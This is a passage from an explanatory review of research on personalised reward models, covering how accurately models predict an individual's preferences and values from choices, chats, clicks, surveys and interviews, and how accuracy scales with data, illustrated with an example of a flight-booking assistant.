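PRISM is more relevant to values than Chatbot Arena because its conversations focus on values and controversial subjects. P-GenRM is about seven points less accurate on PRISM, at 67.5%. People may still prefer an answer for its tone or length, so this figure measures how well the model predicts preferences between answers, and only indirectly how well it represents a person's values.

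### When a written rubric defines the right answer

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, started with 2,830 questions, each from a different user of a question-and-answer website. The users had explained at length what they wanted to know, and an earlier project had turned these explanations into lists of personal criteria. For each question, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that met the user's criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The first answer counts as correct, but no user ever chose between the two.

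The highest accuracy, 75.94%, also came from Gemini 3 Flash, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 75.5% on society and culture and 72.4% on arts and entertainment. The models in the main test saw only the question and the two answers, so these scores don't measure knowledge of the person, even though they are close to P-GenRM's. Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to an overlap between personal criteria and general ones. For example, if someone asks about a problem at work and wants advice on talking to their supervisor, most readers would also prefer an answer that includes that advice.

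Small differences in general quality and style may also have helped the reward models pick the correct answers. Human raters gave the correct answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones about 4.3 to 4.6. After training on similar pairs, a simple classifier that saw only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" could identify the correct answer up to 65% of the time. Several reward models in the test scored close to 65%, which weakens this result as evidence for Ma and colleagues' claim that style isn't enough. Their better evidence is that rewording all the answers hardly changed the reward models' accuracy.

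With the rubric in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash was 97.8–99.1% accurate. The ceiling is that high because a written rubric, unlike a person's preferences, doesn't change. The gap of more than 20 points is therefore a fair measure of how much information the models lacked about each user's wishes. Ma and colleagues tried to narrow it by adding users' earlier questions to the prompt, but this made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

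### Simulated users

Many tests of personalised reward models use simulated users rather than real people, including the three popular benchmarks on which *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods. Two of them, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, define each user by the aspects of quality that the user cares about. The third, PersonalLLM, has eight answers to each request and scores from ten reward models for each answer.

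*PAFO* (2026) describes how to simulate users from these scores. Each user is a set of ten weights, and the user's rating of an answer is the weighted sum of its ten scores. The user chooses the highest-rated of the eight answers and rejects the lowest-rated. *PAFO* creates 100 such users with 20 comparisons each. To make them disagree more, it draws the weights from a distribution that usually puts nearly all of a user's weight on one reward model.

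Simulating users is cheap and lets researchers control how much the users differ, but the task is unlike predicting Marta's choices. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a model could in principle reach 100% accuracy. Comparing the best answer with the worst also leaves out close calls, which are the hardest choices to predict in real people. And because the simulated users' preferences are weighted sums, testing on them can't show whether weighted sums describe human preferences well.

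But the reward models behind these users learned from many people's pooled choices, so they tend to agree with one another, which leaves less for a personalised model to learn. Barreto and colleagues therefore kept only the examples on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. On these, their RFM matched or beat a pooled model in most cases.

Methods can score far higher on simulated users than on real people's choices. Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 users by giving each of them two traits, such as a preference for short responses. After 20 answers from a user, PReF scored 85% and VPL 80% on AUC, a measure on which random guessing scores 50%. VPL's accuracy on the real choices in PersonalRewardBench was only 58%. The measures and the training data differ, so not all of the drop comes from the switch to real people, but 80% on simulated users is still weak evidence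 of how well a method will work for a real person.

Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast when they ran the same methods on two simulated datasets and the Reddit raters' data. The methods differed widely in accuracy on the simulated datasets, but nearly all of them, including the pooled model, did about equally well on the Reddit data, where the raters mostly agreed. P-RLHF had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets and beat separate reward models by up to 6%.

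A reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning scored up to 20% lower on tests of those skills after being fitted to individual simulated users, but its scores hardly changed when it was fitted to individual Reddit raters. Testing with simulated users who have extreme tastes may therefore overstate both the side effects and the benefits of personalisation.

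## How does accuracy change with more data?

A user model can get more data in two ways. An assistant that books flights for Marta could collect more examples of her choices, or its developer could train the underlying model on data from more people. Three bookings are too few to show how much she minds a stopover, and only more evidence about her can fix that. But the model also has to learn which considerations matter to people when they choose flights, and it can learn that from data about other people.

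### What each kind of data improves

Barreto and colleagues worked out how the amount of training data affects a reward model when m people each judge n pairs of answers. Their result is a PAC bound (short for "probably approximately correct"), which gives a limit that an error will stay under with a chosen probability. The error here is the gap between a model's average penalty on the training data and its average penalty across all users:

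gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ when penalties are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. W is the variance within people, meaning how much the penalty varies across one person's comparisons. B is the variance between people, meaning how much their average penalties differ.

Collecting more comparisons from the same people raises n, which shrinks W/n towards zero but leaves B unchanged. Recruiting more people raises m, which shrinks the effect of both W/n and B. When m is large, the limit is roughly √(2g(W/n + B)/m), so quadrupling the number of people roughly halves the limit. The table shows examples with W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

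| People (m) | Comparisons each (n) | Total comparisons | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

With 100 people, even unlimited comparisons would only lower the limit to 0.042, because the developer still couldn't tell how typical those people were.

For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each one comes from a different person. But developers can't collect only one comparison per person, because a model can learn to adapt to individuals only if some of them supply several.

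The system then fits Marta's personal weights to her own comparisons. Only one person is involved at this stage, so B is zero, and each further comparison tends to bring her weights closer to the best ones the shared features allow. If those features leave out something she cares about, more comparisons won't add it.

The results of Barreto and colleagues' experiments with simulated users matched the theory. Accuracy for new users rose with the number of people in the training data. About 30 comparisons from a new user were enough for the model to adapt well, and more helped only slightly. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, so a real person would probably need to supply more comparisons.

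### The first few choices

P-GenRM, the reward model that writes a rubric before judging, uses three of a person's past choices. Zhang and colleagues settled on three after testing one to four on the Chatbot Arena users.

| Past choices | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

With only one or two choices from a user, P-GenRM did worse than the pooled reward model, which scored 67.2% without any data about the individual. If Marta had chosen between drafts only once, her assistant would do better to rely on what most people prefer.

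Zhang and colleagues explain that one choice may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern, but three can show whether a person is consistent. This may partly explain the eight-point jump, although evidence about a person normally builds up more gradually. The plateau is also uncertain because it rests on a single further result. With standard errors this large, a fourth choice could raise or lower accuracy by a few points, and the test doesn't show how ten or fifty would affect it.

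### Two hundred statements about values

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, measured accuracy over a wider range of data per person, on questions much closer to values. The questions came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, trust and morality. They turned 93,279 people's answers to 253 questions into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, they gave language models some of the person's statements and had them pick the ones that person had chosen on 39 other questions.

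The table shows results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and for some simple statistical methods. Answers that point the same way, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", count as the same.

| Prediction from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no personal data | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
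| The most similar people among 1,600 | 70.4% |
| The most similar people among about 92,000 | 73.7% |

The first 50 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 5.8 points, and the next 150 raised it by another 2.9. On average, each of the first 50 raised accuracy about six times as much as each later one. Demographic facts alone did about as well as 50 statements, but adding them to the statements did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

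The benefit varied a lot by subject.

| Subject | No personal data | 200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 72.8% |
| Migration | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Trust in others | 53.9% | 71.8% |
| Ethical values and norms | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7% | 78.6% |

Predictions of religious answers improved most, probably because those answers tend to be correlated, so a few statements about God or prayer make the rest much easier to predict. Someone's view of income inequality may be less useful for predicting their view of competition. GPT-4o already predicted most people's answers about happiness correctly without personal data, so there was little room to improve.

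The statements helped much less when the answer options were more detailed. When GPT-4o had to distinguish "very secure" from "quite secure", 200 statements raised its accuracy only from 33.1% to 35.6%, while using demographics alone gave 40.7%.

Predicting the most common answer was more accurate than using GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o had 200 statements about a person, much as the item mean beat language models in other surveys. But the statements contained far more information than GPT-4o used. Jiang and colleagues' matching method finds the respondents who share the most statements with a person and predicts the answer most of them gave. With the same 200 statements, it was nearly nine points more accurate than the worldwide majority answer. Like the item mean, it needs other people's answers to the question it is predicting.

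Matching improves modestly when there are more people to search. Increasing the pool from 1,600 respondents to about 92,000, nearly 60 times as many, raised accuracy by 3.3 points.

### Whose data

The PAC bound assumes that the people in the training data come from the same population as the future users. If they don't, adding more people to the data may help some users much more than others. Jiang and colleagues introduced the Value Inequity Index to measure differences in accuracy between groups. They divide people into groups on each of 13 demographic dimensions, such as income or continent, and calculate the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the groups. The index is the average of the 13 standard deviations. If a model were 60% accurate for men and 66% for women, sex would contribute a standard deviation of 3 points.

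Models with the same overall accuracy can differ on this index. An earlier version of GPT-4o and the largest Llama model in the test were both 63.7% accurate, but GPT-4o's index was 2.9 and Llama's was 1.9. Training a small Llama model on the survey lowered its index from 3.0 to 2.2. The model's accuracy rose most, by 18 points, in South America, where it had been lowest.

Models trained on people from a single continent usually ranked first or second at predicting people from that continent. A model trained on people from around the world did as well or better on every continent, so a varied sample seems the safest choice.

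The index depends on how easy each group is to predict as well as how well a model serves it. All the respondents from Oceania lived in New Zealand, and their answers were more alike than those from other continents, so a model could be more accurate for them simply because they disagree less with each other.

### Longer interviews

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing a person's current views is enough to predict how they would react to a new situation. The 54 people in the final sample rated their support for policies on health care, surveillance cameras and housing, and how much various reasons mattered to them. They then gave new ratings for hypothetical situations, such as one in which camera footage was kept for only two days. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning, with 8 to 20 questions and answers.

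| Prediction from | Current beliefs | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, interview and survey answers | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

For new situations, a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale.

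The interview and survey answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 40% to 63%. But GPT-4o started below random guessing and finished only five points above always guessing the most common answer. The retest figures are rough because they come from just 13 people.

Still, the personal data mattered. When GPT-4o received another participant's interview, its accuracy on new situations was 39%, so the improvement didn't come just from a longer prompt. An interview with the right person about a different topic was barely more useful. So a long conversation about Marta's views on housing probably wouldn't help her assistant predict how she would react to a change in health policy.

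Putting more of the interview in the prompt made the model Qwen2.5-32B more accurate on current beliefs but less accurate on new situations. Accuracy on current beliefs rose from 68.8% to 73.0% and then 77.2%, while accuracy on new situations fell from 61.8% to 60.7% and then 59.0%, according to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Li and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty of such changes, and their results are only weak evidence that longer interviews reduce accuracy. Compared with five questions and answers, the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by 5.2 points, which was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy in predicting responses to new situations never changed by more than a point, and for 43% of the combinations of person and topic, interview length made no difference to those predictions.

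GPT-4o's errors may explain why more conversation didn't help. On health care, it was 49% accurate at predicting whether a person's view would change, but 89% accurate at predicting the direction. Interviews seem to reveal what matters to people, but not how large a change it would take to shift their views. After an hour's conversation, Marta's assistant might know that she dislikes stopovers and worries about money. It still wouldn't know whether saving £70 is worth seven hours in an airport to her, and another hour on the same themes might not help.

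### Histories that grow too long

An assistant that runs for years will collect far more data than an interview provides. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on long records of real decisions from 2,000 accounts on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as interest rate cuts. The models had to predict which side of a bet an account would end up on, and whether its next trade would be to buy or sell. Accuracy was about 53% on both tasks without any history, while GPT-5.4 with history reached 73% on the final side and 75% on the next trade.

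In a smaller test with 100 accounts, Yang and colleagues varied the length of the history. A modest amount of history provided much of the benefit for predicting an account's final side. Very long histories could make the models worse at estimating how strongly the account would favour that side, probably because a short written profile can't capture a long and varied record. When the models read the trades themselves, their predictions of the next trade kept improving up to the full history.

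More history often comes with more variety, which makes a person harder to summarise. The final side an account took was generally harder to predict for accounts that had bet on more events, despite their longer records. Giving a model the profile of an unrelated account also made its predictions worse than giving it no profile. Betting behaviour depends on money and strategy as well as values, and some accounts may be shared by several people or run by a program.

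Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaFactor*, found a similar curve for personalised answers to questions. Quality rose quickly with the first few items from a user's history, then levelled off, with small dips. They suggest that preferences from unrelated situations can dilute the relevant ones. Their method first selects the kinds of preference relevant to the request, and its advantage was clearest when the history was short. A language model judged the answers, so this curve doesn't directly measure how well the system predicted users' choices.

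Repetition is another reason for curves to flatten. Suppose an assistant wants to estimate how often Marta pays extra to avoid a stop, and any two of her bookings correlate at ρ because she made them in similar circumstances. Then n bookings contain as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between a user's travel bookings (ρ) is 0.1, ten bookings give as much information as 5.3 independent ones, and a hundred give as much as 9.2. However many bookings the user makes, they will never give more information than ten independent ones. A single booking for a different kind of trip could be more informative than another fifty flights to the same city.

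### Why clicks may scale differently

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees, have much more behaviour to learn from. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe one such system at Meta, which has no connection with the PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings. They gave a ranking model between 26 and 240 events from each user's history and fitted a power law to the improvement:

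gain = 0.0131 × L^0.468

The gain in accuracy rose from 0.06% with a history of 26 events to 0.17% with 240. This gain is the percentage fall in normalised entropy, which is the average logarithmic penalty divided by the penalty for always predicting the average rate. Doubling the number of events multiplies the gain by about 1.38, so doubling the gain takes about 4.4 times as many events.

Returns therefore diminish here too, but the curve doesn't plateau within the range tested. It rests on only four measurements, so it can't show what happens beyond 240 events. The gains are so small partly because they are measured against a system that already had its ordinary data about users.

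Researchers at Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, did find a plateau when they trained models on users' payments and other activity in the app (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*). Improvements levelled off beyond about 60 days of history and 30 million users, because people's routines repeat. A typical user produced about six events a day, so 60 days is roughly 360 events. That is more than the longest history in Meta's test, so the two results are compatible. When the researchers compressed the repetitive records into short codes, the models improved further, so the plateau depended partly on the format of the data.

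Longer histories may keep improving predictions of the next click for longer than they improve predictions of values. A click depends on what someone has been doing lately, so each new event can bring fresh information. Values change slowly, so once a model has picked up the broad pattern, most new behaviour only repeats it. The Polymarket results fit this explanation, since predictions of the next trade kept improving for longer than predictions of the final side. Clicks are also what the recommender has to predict, whereas a model has to infer values from behaviour that often has several explanations.

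The choice of measure also matters, because an accuracy curve can look flat while the model is still improving. Suppose Marta takes the direct flight 80% of the time, and more data moves the assistant's estimate of that rate from 75% to 80%. The assistant's average logarithmic penalty falls by about 1.4%, from 0.507 to 0.500, but its accuracy stays at 80% because it predicts the direct flight either way.

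### Where the curves flatten

Most of these curves rise steeply and then flatten, some after three choices and others only after hundreds of events. Part of the difference comes from what each system has to learn. Barreto and colleagues' model has to estimate dozens of personal weights from comparisons alone, so it makes sense that it needs about 30 comparisons. P-GenRM starts with a language model's general knowledge of people and can make a reasonable guess from three choices. But three choices can't reveal how someone ranks ten different values, so P-GenRM probably plateaus early because it can't make use of more data, even though there is more to learn about the person.

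The studies also disagree about whether more data can reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell only when language models read the history as text or worked from a summary of it, and most of the declines were small. Even then, it didn't always fall. For example, it didn't when the models predicted the next trade. Methods that learn how much weight to give each piece of evidence, such as Barreto and colleagues' model and Meta's recommender, kept improving slightly with more data.

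When predicting values, how a system uses data currently seems to matter more than how much it has. Matching people with similar respondents improved on GPT-4o's predictions far more than 150 extra statements did, although part of that advantage came from using other people's answers to the same question.

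## Which kinds of data reveal a person's values best?

Marta's assistant could learn about her values from her chats, her clicks, her choices, the reasons she gives for them, or her answers to questions it picks. No single source is best for everything. Choices show most clearly how much of one thing a person will give up for another, and reasons help predict what the person will do in a new situation. Conversations cover many subjects, but only those that happen to come up. Clicks are plentiful but easy to misread.

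### Ordinary conversation

Yun and colleagues had a language model fill in a values questionnaire for 20 people from their chats with a bot named Day. The bot had instructions to talk like a good friend but none to ask about values. On average, participants sent it 159 messages and chatted for more than three hours over about three and a half weeks. The questionnaire has three questions for each of 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten.

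The model predicted 30.1% of people's own answers exactly, and 63.6% of its predictions were within one point on the six-point scale. Random guessing would get about 17% exactly right and 33–50% within one point. The rank correlation between predicted and reported value scores was about 0.58. The study didn't compare the model with a baseline that predicts the average answer to each item, so part of this agreement may come from knowing what people in general value.

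Weighted kappa is more informative because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and large misses lower it more than small ones. The median kappa across the 19 values was 0.26. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
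| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For freedom of thought, three quarters of the predictions were within a point, but they were almost no help in telling who valued it more. This may be partly because participants' own answers to the questionnaire's three questions on this value hardly correlated with one another.

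The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect its training data caused this. The conversations may have contributed too, because only 6% of the topics concerned culture, while 23% concerned other people and 22% lifestyle. A bias that affects predictions for all users is fairly easy to correct by comparing them with a sample of real answers, which the researchers recommend doing regularly.

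Errors about individuals are harder to correct. The model often treated silence about a subject as a lack of interest in it. One man had never mentioned his country's security, and the model rated how much he cared about it at 2 out of 6, while he rated it at 5. The model also gave another man a 2 for caring about nature, while he gave himself a 6. He had talked about meditation and thought its connection to nature was obvious. For a third participant, the model cited a cheap kebab as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy. Marta might never mention honesty to her assistant because nobody has lied to her lately, and another month of chats about flights and recipes wouldn't show how much she values it.

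But conversation sometimes revealed a value indirectly. Although one participant had never discussed national security, the model correctly predicted his score of 5 for it from his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

### Does feeling understood mean that the model is accurate?

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Because this is an opinion about AI in general, it is weak evidence of how well the model had captured any one participant's values.

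In another part of the study, a language model tried to answer questions about wealth, community and personal matters as each participant would, drawing on four different sources. Participants then rated the answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", without knowing which source each was based on. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers based on participants' chats averaged 77, and those based on their questionnaire scores averaged 73. Answers based on random values still averaged 51, partly because people found them pleasant and general enough to fit almost anyone. Answers written to express the opposite of a person's values scored lowest, at 35.

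The ratings also reflected style as well as content. The chat-based answers could copy a person's writing style, which may explain some of their small lead over the questionnaire-based answers. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes and gave the model just 19 numbers, so it was a far more efficient source than three hours of chat.

In the blind comparison of value charts, five participants preferred the AI's chart to their own, which is better evidence than a general feeling of being understood. But if the two charts had been equally good, about ten people would have picked the AI's. Some of the five had reasons to doubt their own questionnaires. One realised she had misread several questions, and another said she tended to choose answers in the middle, which she attributed to being Korean. For these people, the AI's chart may have been more accurate.

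After choosing, participants read the model's reasoning for each score. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that some found it so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves. The man with the low security score, for example, began to accept the model's explanation, deciding that he just didn't think about security. Once people have read a persuasive explanation, their agreement is no longer an independent check on the model's accuracy. A better test would be whether the model can predict choices they have yet to make.

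### Clicks and viewing time

Social media companies have far more data on what people click, watch and share than on what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well the two agree. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

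Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. The algorithm's political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets, and would be rated higher only about 45% of the time. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

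The study shows that a system can get better at predicting engagement while hardly getting better at finding what people say they want. It doesn't show that clicks are useless, because both sets of tweets already reflected users' deliberate choices about whom to follow, and the study measured averages, not how well each person's clicks predicted that person's wishes.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation. It compares a website to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may hope somebody will take the bowl away.

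In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. Suppose Marta opens a video app after a night shift. Each video is worth v to her deliberate side while she is still interested, and her time would be worth W elsewhere. After each video, she remains interested with probability q. Once she has had enough, each video still has a probability p of drawing her into the next one before she can stop. On average,

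session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wanted to watch, and the second covers the extra ones, which only wasted her time. The table shows three cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
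| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of her sessions, but one doubles her benefit and the other removes it. If p rose any further, she would be better off never opening the app, so her sessions would abruptly fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can vary, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with no net benefit. A company could therefore make its users worse off while sincerely trying to please them.

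The model also suggests that Marta's decision to come back to the app is better evidence of what she wants than the length of her visit, because the deliberate side decides whether to open it. But coming back shows only that she expects to gain something.

Asking people directly about single tweets may reveal their tastes better than their values. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents was about as common as before. Someone can value tolerance and still reject every tweet from the other side. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, there may also have been few civil ones from that side.

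### Choices and the reasons behind them

Choosing between two good things requires a trade-off, unlike making a general statement about one's values. Marta can tell her assistant she cares about both money and comfort, but only a decision such as paying £70 more for a direct flight shows how she weighs them.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared choices with self-descriptions for participants in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings. When a language model followed instructions that participants had written for it, its answers beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. When it used the researchers' reward model instead, its answers won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Choices did better, but language models simulated most of the preferences and judged the answers, so real people might not show the same gap.

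A person's choices don't show how they reached them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Each participant made three choices, each between two patients, and explained why. Many of the explanations didn't fit the weighted sums that reward models often use.

Half of the participants applied thresholds or otherwise treated a feature nonlinearly. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents, but not whether they had one child or two, because they thought the suffering would be enormous either way. Others made the weight of one feature depend on another, for example by counting children only if they were young. Some added up points for each patient, while others went straight to whichever feature they thought most important.

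A model that assumes preferences scale steadily can easily misjudge someone whose preferences have a threshold. Suppose Marta doesn't mind stops of under two hours but will pay £70 to avoid one of seven hours. A model with data on only the £70 choice might estimate that she would pay £10 to avoid each hour of waiting, and book her a flight that costs £15 more to avoid a 90-minute stop. A flexible model could learn the threshold from many more choices, but Marta could explain it in one sentence.

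People also gave weight to the same feature for different reasons. Some favoured patients who had waited longer because those patients needed a kidney urgently, some because they had suffered more on dialysis, and some because taking turns was fair. All three groups might make the same choices today. But if a new treatment made dialysis painless, those who cared about suffering would have less reason to favour these patients, while those who cared about fairness would have as much as before. Some participants counted smoking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for past behaviour. These two groups would differ over a patient who had given up smoking ten years ago.

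Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure about some of their decisions, and some said that more information might change those decisions. A dataset of choices would record confident and hesitant answers in the same way.

However, people's explanations can't replace data on their choices. Most participants said they gave each feature a weight, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. People can also invent reasons afterwards, as some did in Wu's experiment with swapped answers. Keswani and colleagues learned things from their interviews that choices omit, but they didn't test whether a model given these explanations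 would predict later choices better.

They also suggest leaving one detail of an option blank and asking the person to fill it in so that two options are equally good, rather than asking which is better. Marta's assistant could ask how cheap the flight with the seven-hour stop would have to be before she had no preference. Her answer would give the price at which she switches, which might otherwise take several comparisons to find. But the form of a question can change the answer, so the assistant shouldn't treat filled-in blanks and choices as interchangeable.

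### How to pick the next comparison

If an assistant can ask only a few questions, it should avoid those whose answers it can already predict. PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' system of shared features and personal weights, picks comparisons as follows:

1. It fits the user's weights to all the choices so far.
2. It works out which combination of features those choices say least about.
3. It has a language model write two answers that differ in that combination, in opposite directions.
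4. It asks the user to choose, then starts again with the new choice included.

The second step uses a matrix, H, that adds up the information from past choices:

H = Σ P(1 − P) d dᵀ + βI

Here d is the difference between the two answers' features in a past comparison, and P is the probability that the current weights give to one of the answers. I is the identity matrix, and β sets how strongly the method penalises large weights. A comparison counts most when P is 50%, where P(1 − P) is 0.25. At 95% it is less than 0.05, so a nearly certain choice adds only about a fifth as much information. For a new comparison with feature difference d,

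uncertainty = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

PReF looks for the difference d, of a fixed size, that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose Marta has compared three pairs of drafts that differed by 1 in warmth and not at all in brevity, each with P close to 50%. With β = 0.1, the entry in H for warmth is 3 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.85, and the entry for brevity is 0.1. The uncertainty for another comparison of warmth is 1/√0.85, or about 1.1, while for brevity it is 1/√0.1, or about 3.2. The next pair PReF selects will therefore differ in brevity. If P stays near 50%, the uncertainty about brevity falls to 1.7 after one answer, 1.3 after two and 1.1 after three, the same as for warmth.

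In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with simulated users, 15 comparisons picked this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The trial with 28 volunteers did not compare chosen questions with random ones, so it is unknown how many fewer questions real people would need.

### When people are inconsistent

Real people will probably need to answer more than 15 questions, because their answers are less reliable than those in a simulation. If Marta departs from her usual preference 20% of the time, as participants did on the least consistent kidney comparisons, a single answer about brevity has a 20% chance of misrepresenting that preference. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut the risk to about 10%, but tripling the number of questions would cancel out a 2.7-fold reduction. Randomly chosen questions get equally inconsistent answers, so careful selection could still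 require fewer questions.

The problem is worse if the chosen questions are the ones that people answer least consistently, which in Boerstler and colleagues' surveys were the close calls. A simple method that always picks the pair nearest 50% will eventually ask almost entirely about close calls. PReF has less of this problem, at least at first, because it asks about features on which it has little information. Its estimate of whether Marta prefers short drafts may be uncertain even when she is quite certain that she does. Once it has learned her main preferences, more of the remaining uncertainty will concern choices that she herself finds difficult.

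The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for inconsistent answers on close calls, so these alone needn't bias the weights. Careless clicks on easy questions do more damage, because the formula treats them as strong evidence. Answers that depend on the wording and preferences that change partway through also do more damage than inconsistency on close calls. Each of these errors has more influence when there are few answers. A developer could repeat some questions to measure a user's consistency, and let people say they have no preference.

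Hard comparisons can still be useful if the assistant uses them to start a conversation, even though a single answer may be unreliable. Keswani and colleagues deliberately used two comparisons on which many of Boerstler and colleagues' participants had changed their answers. People had to explain which features mattered more when the features conflicted, whereas they decided quickly and revealed little about their priorities when every feature that mattered favoured the same patient.

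### Letting a language model conduct the interview

PReF's questions can cover only features that its reward model already represents, and these may not include arriving in time for dinner with one's father. A language model can generate open-ended questions about what matters to Marta and base each new question on her last answer. Researchers call this generative active task elicitation (GATE).

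Keswani and colleagues' interviews suggest how this could work, although people conducted them. The interviewer first asked which facts about a patient should matter. A short program then took two of the facts the participant had named and created a pair of patients who differed only in those, so that one fact favoured the first patient and the other favoured the second. Marta's assistant could do the same. If she mentioned price and arrival time, it could offer her a cheap flight that lands at ten in the evening and a more expensive one that lands at five. It could then ask why she chose that flight, and change one detail to check that it had understood. If she picked the earlier flight because of the dinner, she should lose interest in it once the dinner moves to the next day.

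The questions need to concern the decisions that the assistant will face, but a few may be enough. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, seven answers predicted purchases better than a full survey history. Four were about restraint in spending and three were about a taste for unusual brands. The seven answers also came with a rule for when each set applied, so the improvement didn't come from the choice of questions alone.

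An interview isn't clearly better than a good set of fixed questions. In Park and colleagues' study, survey answers predicted people about as well as a two-hour interview. Interviews are better when nobody knows beforehand what to ask, but they give a language model more opportunity to influence the answers. Yun and colleagues suggest that an AI should sometimes ask what people think before giving its own view. If Marta's assistant first tells her that she seems to care little about security, and explains why, her reply will partly depend on how convincing the explanation was.

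## Which errors would remain with unlimited data?

Well-chosen questions and longer records reduce the errors caused by too little evidence about a person. But suppose Marta's assistant had records of thousands of her choices on every subject, enough for random noise to average out, and she never changed her mind over that period. The assistant could then predict her choices as well as any model could and still be wrong about what she values.

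### A pull that Marta would disown

Marta asks about her father's heart medication, and the assistant offers two answers. Answer A is short and clear, and she values it at 1.0. Answer B is longer but less useful, and she values it at 0.6. But B's length makes it look thorough, which adds a pull of 0.8 towards it when she chooses. If someone pointed this out to her, she would say she doesn't care about length and wishes it didn't affect her.

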